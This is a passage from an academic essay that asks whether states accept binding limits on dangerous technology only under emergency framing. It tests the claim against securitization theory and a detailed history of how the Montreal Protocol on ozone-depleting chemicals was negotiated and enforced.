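# Does binding international cooperation on dangerous technology require emergency framing?

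## The claim, and how a historical case can test it

Governments have agreed on international limits for some dangerous technologies and failed to agree on limits for others. They have banned biological weapons by treaty, phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and set common safety rules for airliners. Scholars of international relations disagree about why governments accept such limits. Some scholars, and many campaigners, hold that states bind themselves only in an emergency, when they come to see a technology as a threat to survival that justifies steps ordinary politics would rule out. The question now matters to people who want international rules for artificial intelligence, because they have to choose how to present the danger.

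In its strongest form, the claim is that no state accepts a binding limit on a dangerous technology unless its leaders first accept that the technology threatens survival. States guard their sovereignty, especially the right to decide what they build for their own defence. A limit makes them give up profit or military advantage now, while the benefit is the absence of a disaster, which states that gave up nothing also enjoy. At home, the ministries, firms and legislators who stand to lose can often block the agreement. An appeal to survival is supposed to overcome all these obstacles at once. *The Ultimate Collective Problem* (2017), a University of Sydney thesis on climate policy, raises the question of whether invoking security can make an issue so important that "veto players", the actors able to block a policy, can no longer do so. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure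 to establish existential security*, goes further about nuclear weapons, arguing that failure to act on a security logic centred on humanity's survival will be catastrophic and will also defeat the purpose of national security.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

The vocabulary for this debate comes from securitization theory, which the Danish scholar Ole Wæver began in the late 1980s and developed with Barry Buzan and others, a group known as the Copenhagen School. Wæver proposed treating "security" as something people do with words, much as a person makes a promise by saying "I promise". Realist scholars had treated threats as facts about the world and had focused mostly on military ones.

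Juha Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024) sets out the elements of securitization. A speaker with some standing declares that something valued, usually a state, faces a threat to its existence. Theorists call the thing under threat the referent object. The speaker asks for exceptional measures, ones that break the rules of everyday politics, and an audience accepts or refuses. Securitization means the whole sequence, including acceptance. Until an audience accepts, there is only security framing, which is language that presents an issue as a threat to the survival of a state or of humanity. Emergency framing is language that presents exceptional action as needed now. The two often occur together, but a minister can call for emergency spending after a flood without suggesting that the flood threatens the country's survival.

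Whether an issue has been securitized depends largely on which audience accepts the emergency framing. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* discusses the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. The prime minister, Tony Blair, did not win over public opinion, but he won the vote in Parliament, whose assent gave him the power to act. For an international limit, the corresponding audience is the governments that have to sign and the legislatures that have to ratify. A petition with a million names is therefore evidence of framing but only weak evidence of securitization.

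Scholars have never agreed on how to tell whether an audience has accepted an emergency framing. One proposal is to treat a change of policy as the sign of acceptance. That may work for some purposes, but it would make the claim here untestable. If signing a binding limit counted as proof that states had accepted an emergency, no case could count against the claim. The evidence about framing has to come from something other than the outcome, such as speeches, negotiating records and the reasons officials gave at the time.

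The original theory doesn't recommend securitization either. Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics", and in the long run the Copenhagen School preferred desecuritization, which Hansen (2011), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, describes as moving an issue out of emergency mode and back into normal political bargaining. Hansen also separates issues that governments debate, fund and decide on from issues that they leave alone. Without emergency language, an issue may be neglected, but it may equally go to a funded committee for routine work, a possibility that advocates of such language sometimes leave out.

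Vuori also argues that securitization is neither necessary nor sufficient for dealing with a threat. Governments can take security measures without framing the threat as an emergency, though they may lose public trust. They can also win acceptance for that framing and then handle the threat badly. Vuori is writing about security policy in general, not treaties, so this argument doesn't settle whether binding limits require emergency framing. But anyone who claims they do is going beyond securitization theory and needs separate evidence.

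Risk framing is one of the ordinary alternatives to emergency framing. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguishes threats, which cause harm directly, from risks, which are about the conditions that make harm possible. People who speak of threats look for defence against the cause, while those who speak of risks look for long-term precaution. Corry argues that much of what others had called the securitization of climate change was really talk of risk. In the cases that follow, risk framing means presenting an issue as a danger to reduce through ordinary regulation, precaution and the weighing of costs and benefits. It can be urgent in tone, but it doesn't demand that the normal rules be suspended.

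### When the thing to protect is humanity

Most securitization is national and aims to protect the state, usually against a rival. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, called larger-scale cases macrosecuritization. Their examples include the Cold War and the war on terror as well as nuclear weapons and climate change, so the term also covers the defence of a civilization or an ideology. A narrower sense is more useful here, covering only the protection of humanity as a whole.

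Emergency claims are less effective at the global scale. Buzan and Wæver's school had long noted how hard it is to find an audience for security claims at that level. National law commonly lets a government gain powers by declaring an emergency. As Vuori points out, an international declaration of a climate emergency recognizes a threat and stresses its seriousness, but gives officials no new authority. A speaker who has persuaded a global audience still has to persuade governments one by one.

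Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, built the most developed theory of when emergency framing works. In *Existential Security* (2020), he proposed a framework for security policy centred on humankind's survival in the face of human-made dangers that could bring civilizational collapse or extinction. In his doctoral dissertation, he then asked why states so rarely act on such dangers. He called this pattern macrosecuritization failure. It occurs when an actor with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue frames it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralize the danger.

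Sears focuses on the great powers because no world authority exists that could speak or act for humanity. In his account, their leaders face two competing security narratives. The humanity-centred narrative treats the technology itself as the enemy and calls for mutual restraint, while the national narrative treats the rival who might get the technology first as the enemy and calls for staying ahead. The great powers can reach consensus when the humanity-centred narrative prevails, but when the national one does, they fear each other more than the common danger. According to Sears, which narrative prevails depends on how stable the distribution of power is, the strength and interests of the domestic actors promoting each narrative, and what leaders themselves believe about the threat. He developed this explanation using the cases of atomic energy, biological weapons and AI, and he counted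 the ozone hole among the at least partial successes.

The theory is persuasive about rivalry, but people sometimes draw more from it than it supports. Sears explains when macrosecuritization succeeds. He selected cases in which someone had tried to frame a danger as a threat to humanity, and compared the attempts that moved states to act with those that did not. Because every case included such an attempt, the comparison cannot show whether states would act without one. He also defines failure by whether states responded adequately, so the claim that they respond adequately only when macrosecuritization succeeds is close to a tautology.

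*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears by adding the problem of timing. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary by the same author, explains that people disagree about whether a new technology threatens humanity at all, and by the time they agree, social arrangements have formed around it that make it hard to remove. Advocates can read this as a reason to raise the alarm early, but it is also a reason to expect an early alarm to fail, because the audience is not yet convinced.

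Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, raise a more basic objection to the project. They credit Sears with making explicit what writers on existential risk had left vague, but ask who would do the securing. People differ greatly in how much they cause extreme risks and how exposed they are to them, so "humanity" is not a single population with a single interest, and powerful states have a long record of violence in its name. Whoever defines humanity and decides which measures its survival requires acquires something like a sovereign's power. Hobson and Corry also worry about treating risks as threats. Because risks are everywhere, rather than specific and looming as threats are, a politics of emergency aimed at them has no natural stopping point. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" as a sign that such a politics may lead to planetary surveillance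 and pre-emptive policing. In their worst case, existential security becomes a set of practices that a global security elite carries out as an extension of "existing international hierarchies".

This argument is conceptual. Hobson and Corry do not test it on any agreement, and they do not show that emergency framing fails to produce limits. They separate two outcomes that advocates tend to treat as one, getting a limit and protecting people. A case can have different results on the two, since a treaty could hold firm and still serve the strong at the expense of the weak.

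### Necessary, helpful or harmful

Three claims are in play, and they need different evidence.

The first is that emergency framing is necessary for any binding limit. One clear counterexample would refute this. It would have to involve a real danger and a binding limit, accepted by states that did not accept that there was an emergency. Showing that somebody used alarming words would not save the claim, because somebody nearly always does. A shock does not count as emergency framing either. A shock is an event, such as an accident or a discovery, that suddenly draws attention to a danger, and governments can respond to one with inquiries and technical rules as easily as with talk of survival.

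The opposite kind of case, with plenty of emergency language but no resulting limit, doesn't refute the claim, because the claim is only that emergency framing is necessary for a limit, not that it is sufficient.

The claim that emergency framing helps means that it makes agreement more likely, faster or stronger. No number of agreements reached without it can refute this, because states might have agreed sooner, or on deeper cuts, with more alarm. Testing the claim requires comparing cases that are alike in other respects, and history supplies few of those. The claim that emergency framing harms has two versions. It may make agreement less likely, for instance by turning a shared problem into a contest between rivals, as Sears fears the national narrative will. Or it may help produce an agreement but cause other harm. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, lists what critics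 associate with securitization: wider executive power, secrecy, suspended individual rights and state violence. Emergency framing could also both help and harm. The same speech could speed up a treaty and damage civil liberties, and framing a danger around humanity could help even if framing it around the nation does damage.

A defender of the claim can also respond to a good counterexample by narrowing the claim, most obviously to technologies with military value. The defender may say that states gave up refrigerants without a sense of emergency because refrigerants have no military use, and that weapons, or technologies that could become weapons, are different. This is a fair response, and an important one for AI, but the narrower claim rests on many fewer cases, mostly from arms control, and civil examples no longer count for or against it. The defender also has to fix the boundary in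 advance, because if it moves to exclude each new counterexample, no historical case can test the claim.

### What "binding" means, and when a limit needs enforcing

A binding limit is a restriction that a state is legally obliged to keep, or that it cannot break without a real penalty imposed by others. Binding limits vary in strength. Under a treaty duty, a state that has ratified must comply for as long as it remains a party, though some treaty duties have no penalty behind them. Some agreements include an opt-out, which lets a state give notice that it will not apply a particular rule, so the rule binds only the states that have not opted out. Under an access sanction, a state that does not meet a shared standard loses entry to a market, an airspace or a network, sometimes even when no treaty mentions the standard. A voluntary standard carries no legal duty and no penalty, so it is not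 a binding limit unless others start to refuse access to those who ignore it.

The idea behind access sanctions comes from Hathaway and Shapiro's *Outcasting* (2011), which answers the old complaint that international law is not real law because it has no police. They argue that legal systems from medieval Iceland onward have enforced rules by exclusion, denying rule-breakers the benefits of cooperation, and that international bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the Universal Postal Union leave this enforcement to their member states. They acknowledge that exclusion works only where there is a benefit to withhold, and that it favours the powerful over the weak.

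Whether an agreement needs a penalty depends on the kind of problem it solves. In a coordination problem, each party wants to do what the others do. Suppose two states must choose between technical standards A and B for equipment that has to work together. The first number in each cell below is the outcome's value to State 1, and the second is its value to State 2.

| | State 2 uses A | State 2 uses B |
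|---|---|---|
| **State 1 uses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **State 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

State 1 would rather settle on A, and State 2 on B. But once they have settled on A, State 1 would fall from 3 to 0 by switching alone, and State 2 from 2 to 0, so neither needs to be monitored.

In a collaboration problem, each party gains by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, applied here to a limit on a dangerous technology.

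| | State 2 keeps the limit | State 2 breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State 1 breaks it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If State 2 keeps the limit, State 1 gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by breaking it. If State 2 breaks it, State 1 gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. Either way, State 1 gets 1 more by breaking the limit. The same holds for State 2, so both break it and get 2, when they could each have had 3. A penalty larger than 1 changes the result. With a penalty of 2, a lone violator gets 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from keeping the limit. If inspectors catch only some violations, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must exceed 1, so a penalty of 2 deters only when the chance of detection is above 50%.

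Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, distinguished coordination, which enforces itself, from collaboration, which requires ways to monitor cheating and secure compliance. He reserved the word "self-enforcing" for cases where defection immediately harms the defector, and the harm comes from the defection itself rather than from others' response to it. By that standard, an access sanction is enforcement, even if it runs smoothly. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warned against treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation.

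The second table also shows what emergency framing could change. Suppose both governments come to believe that any violation, by either side, brings a disaster that lowers each one's payoff by 2. Breaking the limit alone is now worth 2 and keeping it together is still worth 3, so the temptation to cheat is gone. The fear of being cheated remains, because if the other side breaks the limit, keeping it yields −1 and breaking it yields 0. Each government will hold back only if it trusts the other to do so, so inspectors would still have a role even after a fully successful macrosecuritization. Now suppose instead that each government comes to see falling behind its rival as a threat to its own survival, so that keeping the limit alone is worth −10 instead of 1. The temptation to cheat is unchanged, but misplaced trust is now ruinous. Stein thought the stakes in international politics were typically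 high enough that fear of exploitation would make states defect unless they had a collaborative agreement.

The tables give defenders of the necessity claim another way to discount a counterexample. If a civil case turns out to be a coordination problem, it shows that states can cooperate without emergency framing when none of them is tempted to cheat, which hardly anyone disputed. A counterexample is much stronger evidence when states gave up something they valued to accept the limit and could have gained by breaking it.

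The same questions apply to each case below: how people framed the danger, who framed it, whether they did so before or after states agreed on the limits, what exactly was binding, and why states complied. The order of events is especially important because, as Vuori notes, securitization can legitimate past acts as well as future ones. A president who calls a treaty the rescue of humanity at the signing ceremony may have negotiated it as a trade measure. Compliance needs its own explanation because alarm may lead governments to negotiate and then fade within a year or two, while the limit has to hold for decades.

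## The ozone layer: was the Montreal Protocol agreed as an emergency?

In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to cut production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap industrial chemicals that many scientists suspected of destroying the ozone layer. The limits were legally binding, they cost money, and the danger turned out to be real. If governments accepted them without believing that they faced an emergency, the Montreal Protocol is a clear counterexample to the claim that binding cooperation requires emergency framing. Accounts differ on whether governments believed this. Sears counted the ozone hole among the macrosecuritizations (attempts to frame an issue as a threat to all humanity) that at least partly succeeded, while the diplomat who led the American delegation remembered an argument over an unproven risk.

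### From hypothesis to phase-out

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and harm crops and sea life. CFCs came into use in the 1930s, and manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics because they were stable and non-toxic. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, concluded that this stability made CFCs dangerous. Because CFCs don't break down in the lower atmosphere, they drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone in a chain reaction that can go on for decades. Richard Benedick, later the chief US negotiator, recounted this history to the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) and stressed that the chemists had found the problem by accident.

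The first controls were national. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* treats ozone as a domestic American issue that only later became a diplomatic one. In 1977 Congress authorized the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the stratosphere and so endanger public health. The agency therefore did not have to wait for proof. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans.

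International talks produced the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985. It committed its members to research and general cooperation, but the conference failed to agree on any cuts. Delegates instead asked for scientific and economic workshops, followed by new negotiations towards a protocol in 1987 if possible. The State Department described this timetable in papers that Benedick (1987) attached to *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, a briefing for his superiors. Diplomats had set the timetable two months before the news from Antarctica.

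In May 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about 40% lower in early spring than it had been in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish a result so far from what the models predicted. A NASA satellite had recorded the same drop, but according to the National Academies, nobody had yet analysed the data. When researchers did, they confirmed the loss but could not explain it.

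Formal negotiations opened in December 1986 and ended on 16 September 1987. The Protocol froze CFCs at their 1986 level and then cut them in stages to half that level. It froze halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, but did not cut them.

The proof came after the protocol was signed. About two weeks later, scientists on an expedition to Antarctica announced finding high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal loss of ozone so far. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also thinned, by small but significant amounts, over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and that CFCs and halons were responsible for the Antarctic hole. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs, halons and the solvent carbon tetrachloride altogether, as the historians Grevsmühl and Briday note in *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (2023).

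### What the negotiators set aside

Benedick testified that during the talks most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly that did not fit the theory and could have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes. The models predicted no global depletion at existing emissions for at least another twenty years, and the few measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level had gone down. Benedick also said he had insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the science, because he did not want to give opponents something to use against it, and that environmental groups in the 1980s had "generally avoided invoking apocalypse".

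He was speaking eighteen years later about his own success and wanted to draw a lesson for climate campaigners, some of whom he thought had been alarmist. He may have remembered a little more restraint than there was. In January 1987 the Environmental Research Foundation's *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #6* led with an EPA forecast that ozone loss could give Americans 40 million skin cancers.

He has good support on the central point, though. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, concluded that all records of the negotiations were consistent with the claim that negotiators did not consider the hole. Grevsmühl and Briday, who quote Parson, found the same account in government sources and in interviews with participants. They explain leaving the hole out as a strategy that the United States pressed on the other delegations, because the negotiations could collapse if a treaty rested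 on the hole and scientists then traced it to something other than CFCs.

A background paper for a cabinet-level meeting on 20 May 1987 also described the hole as a seasonal loss whose cause "is not established" and whose global implications, if any, were unknown. The paper, held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone*, reported that one network of ground instruments showed no trend in ozone, while satellites and a smaller network showed a decline. It said the decline might come from a drifting sensor, a volcanic eruption, changes in the sun or CFCs.

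### The argument inside the White House

The United States is a good case for checking what leaders believed, because it was the largest producer and user of CFCs, led the push for controls, and has since declassified many of the relevant papers.

The Reagan administration settled its position in the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee under Attorney General Edwin Meese. The State Department and the EPA wanted a freeze, an automatic 20% cut and then a further 30% cut. Donald Hodel, the secretary of the interior, led a group of officials who doubted the science and feared the cost. According to the National Security Archive (2024), which published many of the documents, a "major break" came in May 1987, when the president's Council of Economic Advisers weighed the costs of controls against the benefits.

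In *Ozone Background Paper*, Moore (1987) set out the calculation for the economists. He took the EPA's estimate that a freeze plus a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans then alive or born by 2075. Using standard values for a life saved and discounting deaths far in the future, he put the benefit at $1,328 billion, or roughly $1.3 million per death avoided. The controls would cost at most $13 billion, so benefits exceeded costs by about 100 to 1. The further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, a benefit of $106 billion, and also looked justified, though by a smaller margin.

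Moore counted the nearly one million deaths in a cost-benefit analysis, though a campaigner could have presented them as a national emergency. The talking points for the 20 May meeting opened with a recommendation that officials stand back and consider their ultimate objective, "an environmental policy in which the benefits outweigh the costs". They also listed weaknesses in the estimate, which assumed that people would not change their behaviour and that doctors would find no better treatment for cancer. They put the alternative of covering up in economic terms too, noting that people would pay a good deal to go outside without heavy sun protection. Hodel's side had more trouble with the idea of covering up, because newspapers mocked a plan for Americans to protect themselves with hats and sunglasses when word of it got out.

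The Council of Economic Advisers described its change of mind in talking points for a meeting with Reagan on 18 June, *Domestic Policy Council with the President* (1987). Its economists wrote that they had been sceptical at first, because environmentalists had too often been like the boy who cried wolf, but had come to support a strong treaty after examining the data. They also wrote of a responsibility to later generations, and DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, confirms that officials recognized ethical questions about risk and fairness between generations. Moral argument had a place in the decision, but the economists treated past alarm as a reason for suspicion.

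Secretary of State George Shultz used similar language. In a letter to Meese on 1 June, he called the American position "a prudent approach to risk management". He did mention a growing consensus on the threat to the ozone layer, but the consequences he listed if the government weakened its position were lost credibility abroad, a political backlash at home and, worst for American industry, controls that would bind only the United States.

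The risk that the United States would regulate CFCs alone came from ordinary domestic law. An environmental group had sued the EPA, and a court order required the agency to propose a decision on further CFC regulation by 1 December 1987. A 1977 law set a low threshold for action. Bills before Congress called for American cuts of up to 95%, and on 5 June the Senate voted 80–2 for a treaty with an automatic cut of at least half. Officials who disliked the treaty could no longer count on preserving the status quo by blocking it, because the result might well be stricter rules for American firms and none for foreign competitors. Advocates of emergency framing expect an appeal to survival to overcome domestic vetoes, but in this case a lawsuit and the 1977 law did much to overcome them.

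Reagan received the options in the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987). Only the State Department and the EPA wanted the further 30% cut to take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voted to reverse it. Six agencies wanted it to require a majority vote in favour, and three wanted no commitment. Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June that he did not yet have the answers. By 24 June he had initialled the automatic cut, overruling the dissenters in his cabinet.

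Nobody knows exactly why Reagan decided as he did. Benedick credited Shultz's interventions. The National Security Archive infers that the cost-benefit analysis counted heavily, and adds that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the conservatives in the administration. Some scholars point to the skin cancers that doctors removed from Reagan in 1985 and 1987. Such a scare might lead someone to take ultraviolet radiation seriously without believing that the nation's survival was at stake. The White House (1987) instructions to the delegation, dated 25 June, placed the negotiation among "our efforts to adopt sound environmental policies".

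Officials did raise national security, but as a reason for weaker limits. Halons had defence uses, so officials favoured freezing them rather than cutting them. The Defense and Commerce departments wanted to exempt CFC-113 from the automatic 20% cut because the military had no substitute for it. Reagan kept CFC-113 in the cut and asked for only a freeze on halons.

### The evidence for a sense of crisis

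The best evidence on the other side is a set of satellite maps. From late 1985, NASA scientists mapped satellite readings of the southern hemisphere in bright false colours with sharp boundaries, which made a gradual thinning look like a hole as big as a continent. Grevsmühl and Briday trace how these maps spread. The *New York Times* printed one on 7 November 1985. Television stations in the United States, France, Germany and Switzerland showed animated versions, and a documentary called *The hole in the sky* aired on British television on 3 September 1987, days before the final round of talks. The maps also appeared in an international scientific assessment that governments relied on.

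Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who chaired that assessment, showed delegates pictures of the hole at the start of the Montreal talks. He later said in an interview that the pictures had made an important impression, especially on European Community delegates. One delegate compared the official decision to ignore the hole with a judge striking a remark from the record after the jury has heard it: "You can strike it from the record but it's in their brain".

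This is a good reason not to conclude that the hole had no effect just because it is missing from the formal record. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect was, which Grevsmühl and Briday acknowledge nobody can measure. Only a handful of images circulated before the signing, and the press gave ozone little coverage in absolute terms, far less than it gave the loss of the space shuttle Challenger or the Chernobyl accident. *New Scientist* ran many articles in favour of a strict treaty in those two years but never printed an image of the hole.

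Karen Litfin, a political scientist who studied the language of the negotiations in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), argued that talk of a "hole" helped create "a sense of crisis" among influential people. She assigned a large role to "knowledge brokers" such as Watson, who carried findings from scientists to policymakers and chose how to present them. Grevsmühl and Briday adopt her phrase, but in their account the crisis led delegates to the precautionary principle, which holds that a government may act against a serious danger before it has proof. Under Corry's distinction between threats and risks, long-term precaution belongs with risk. So even the scholars who most emphasize the crisis describe a result that looks more like risk framing than emergency framing.

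The sociologist Sheldon Ungar went further and called the ozone hole a "hot crisis". In his account, people understood it through simple metaphors from popular culture, felt it as a concrete danger in their own lives, and talked about it as one surprising event followed another. He wanted to explain why the public took up ozone so readily but responded much less to global warming. His account could be right about public attention without explaining why governments signed the protocol.

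Sears's classification is harder to assess because he did not study the ozone case in depth. It shows how he interprets the case using his theory, but it is not evidence that leaders in 1987 accepted that ozone loss threatened survival.

### Public alarm and security framing

Much of the disagreement comes from using "crisis" to mean both public alarm and a threat to survival. The public was alarmed. ADST's *From Domestic Pains to Global Gains*, a profile of a State Department official who worked on the treaty, describes how fears of skin cancer and cataracts spread quickly after 1985. According to The Oxford Scientist, the manufacturer DuPont told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis" to justify American controls ahead of other countries, which suggests that others were claiming there was one. But security framing requires a claim that survival is at stake, and people who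 fear cancer can want a chemical regulated, as they do pesticides, without making that claim.

There were some grounds for calling ozone depletion an emergency. Without an ozone layer, life on land would be in serious trouble, and Benedick told the Senate in 2005 that the layer was essential to life as it currently exists. But in 1987, none of the agencies in the options paper proposed anything exceptional. They argued about percentages, voting rules and the date of the next scientific review.

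The negotiating governments also differed in their responses. Early in the talks an Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The European Community was at first the main opponent of controls, but by June 1987 it had proposed a freeze and a 20% cut, and had agreed to consider another 30%. Shultz attributed the change to scientific consensus and American lobbying, and Watson thought the pictures had helped. American papers can't establish why the Community changed its position, since they record what Americans believed about Europeans.

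Anyone who wants to show that ozone was securitized before the signing should therefore look in the European records for evidence that ministers or officials accepted that ozone loss threatened survival, and changed their position for that reason. A delegate's memory of a striking slide would not be enough. Those who deny securitization, for their part, have yet to explain from European sources why the Europeans changed their minds. They don't have to prove that the ozone hole was irrelevant, since a shock can also lead to ordinary regulation.

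The 1990 phase-out supports the case for emergency framing better than the 1987 agreement does. The 1987 limits were modest, and the parties replaced them with total bans within three years. By then scientists had shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole, that ozone was thinning over populated countries, and that the models behind the Protocol had underestimated the damage. Benedick called these findings "profoundly disquieting", and some governments may well have felt by then that they faced an emergency.

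Even so, the phase-out was less of a break than it looks. In November 1986 the State Department had already authorized its negotiators to seek reductions of as much as 95%. The draft that the chairman of the talks circulated in April 1987 made the eventual elimination of the chemicals an objective and scheduled the first review of the limits for 1990, with a panel of scientists to report beforehand. By the London meeting, the parties had much stronger evidence, and chemical companies were working on substitutes. Because the evidence and the alarm came at the same time, it is hard to say how much each contributed. Someone defending the emergency explanation would need to find governments in 1988–90 that cited survival and set aside the usual weighing of costs. Grevsmühl and Briday's study of the images ends with the signing in September 1987, so it does not help here.

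Alarm sped up one later step. Early in 1992, NASA scientists warned that a hole might open over the Arctic. The Senate voted 96–0 for faster action, and President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline for ending CFC production from 2000 to the end of 1995. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a hostile account, accuses NASA and its allies in Congress of raising the alarm too early for political ends, and the Arctic hole did not appear that spring. Whatever the scientists' motives, the episode supports the claim that emergency framing can help, but not that a binding limit requires it, because the limit was already in force.

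### How far the case refutes the claim

One state that agreed to binding limits without accepting that there was an emergency is enough to refute the claim that emergency framing is necessary, and the United States in 1987 is a strong candidate. Its leaders faced a real danger and agreed to costly cuts. Economists warned that other producers would free-ride if the country acted alone, so this was not a simple coordination problem. The surviving papers show that officials reached the decision by considering cost estimates, legal pressure at home and their wish to bind competitors to the same rules. They may well have had the pictures of the ozone hole in mind, but there is no sign that Reagan or his cabinet accepted that there was an emergency.

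So binding cooperation does not always require emergency framing, but the ozone case gives some support to a narrower claim, that leaders may need such framing when the costs are high or the estimates disagree. The United States accounted for 27% of world CFC use. If American cuts alone had delivered only 27% of the estimated benefit, that would still have been about $359 billion, or roughly 28 times the cost. This is a crude calculation, since rising use elsewhere could have cancelled part of the gain, but it suggests that the United States had much less temptation to cheat than a state in a standard prisoner's dilemma. When an ordinary calculation favours action this strongly, leaders hardly need to hear that survival is at stake.

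Military value is the other obvious place to draw the line, and the treatment of halons offers some support for drawing it there. Fire extinguishing accounted for only about 6,000 tonnes of American use in 1985 but a fifth of that use's potential to destroy ozone, yet the government sought only a freeze on halons for defence reasons. But Reagan kept CFC-113 in the automatic cut despite the Defense Department's objection, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase out halons as well, though neither chemical was a weapon.

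## The ozone layer: how the Protocol made its limits hold

The 1987 limits were modest, but every state has since joined the treaty, and the Ozone Secretariat, its administrative office, reports that the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Alarm could hardly have kept governments complying for almost forty years, whatever moved them to sign. They complied mostly because of how negotiators wrote the treaty and what the chemical companies stood to gain from it.

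### Counting the chemicals

Article 2 of the 1987 text required each industrialized country to hold its CFCs at their 1986 level from July 1989, then cut them to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. The freeze on halons began in 1992.

Negotiators first had to agree on what to limit. Robert Reinstein, a trade official who negotiated this article for the United States, described the dispute in an oral history published by ADST. The Americans wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, while the European Community wanted to limit only production. European firms exported about 40% of their output, so they could have met a production limit by cutting exports, leaving importing countries short while still supplying customers at home. Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend at the European Commission worked out a compromise in which the treaty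 would limit both. Neither could propose it because both had instructions to hold firm, so they got a Swedish delegate to propose it and then promised to take the idea home.

Under Article 3, governments weight each chemical by its ozone-depletion potential, which is the damage a tonne of it does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. Suppose a country had these figures for 1986, in tonnes:

| | Weight | Produced | Imported | Exported |
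|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 1.0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 5,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Weighted total | | 14,000 | 1,000 | 3,800 |

The country's consumption was 14,000 + 1,000 − 3,800 = 11,200 weighted tonnes. A 50% cut lets it consume 5,600 weighted tonnes and produce 7,000, plus a small extra production allowance, partly for supplying developing countries. It could use its whole consumption allowance on 5,600 tonnes of CFC-11, 7,000 tonnes of CFC-113 (7,000 × 0.8 = 5,600), or any mixture, so it could cut first wherever cutting was cheapest. Halons, with weights as high as 10, formed a separate group, and a country could not offset extra halons by using less CFC.

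### Tightening the limits without new ratification

A treaty amendment normally binds only the states that ratify it. Article 2 of the Protocol makes an unusual exception for chemicals already under control. The parties can "adjust" the schedule for these chemicals by consensus or, if consensus fails, by a two-thirds majority. In the 1987 text, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Since 1990 it has had to include a majority among developing countries and a majority among the other parties. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice. In practice, the parties have reached agreement without voting.

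The London decisions of 1990 show how adjustments and amendments differed in practice. The parties adopted the total phase-out of CFCs and halons as an adjustment, which took effect in March 1991. Controls on carbon tetrachloride, a chemical new to the treaty, needed an amendment, which came into force only in August 1992 and at first bound only the states that had ratified it. In 1992 the parties used another adjustment to move the CFC phase-out date for industrialized countries from 2000 to 1996. A government that could not accept an adjustment could legally avoid it only by leaving the treaty, and it would then have faced the treaty's restrictions on trade with outsiders.

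The parties draw on expert panels when deciding whether to adjust the limits. Article 6 requires them to review the limits at least every four years, using assessments of the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost. Reinstein thought the technical and economic panel was extremely important because industry experts sat on it as equals with government experts. He also had chemical company staff behind him in negotiations. When someone proposed in 1990 to control every form of trichloroethane, he asked them about it, and they told him that one form had different uses and no effect on the ozone layer. The obvious drawback is that the people who know whether a substitute will work often have a financial interest in selling one.

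### The trade ban

Article 4 restricts trade with states outside the treaty. Reinstein, who negotiated this article too, wanted restrictions in three stages: on the chemicals, on products containing them, and on products made with them, such as electronics. He got a ban on trade in the chemicals, a promise to list products containing them, and a study of whether the third stage was feasible. The parties later listed goods such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and dropped the third stage as impractical. To keep the article consistent with world trade rules, negotiators exempted any non-member that could show it was taking equivalent measures. Reinstein remembered the exemption applying only to Colombia.

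This is an access sanction, and it changes the incentives to join. Protecting the ozone layer looks like a collaboration problem, but the economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a trade ban can turn the decision to join into something closer to a coordination problem.

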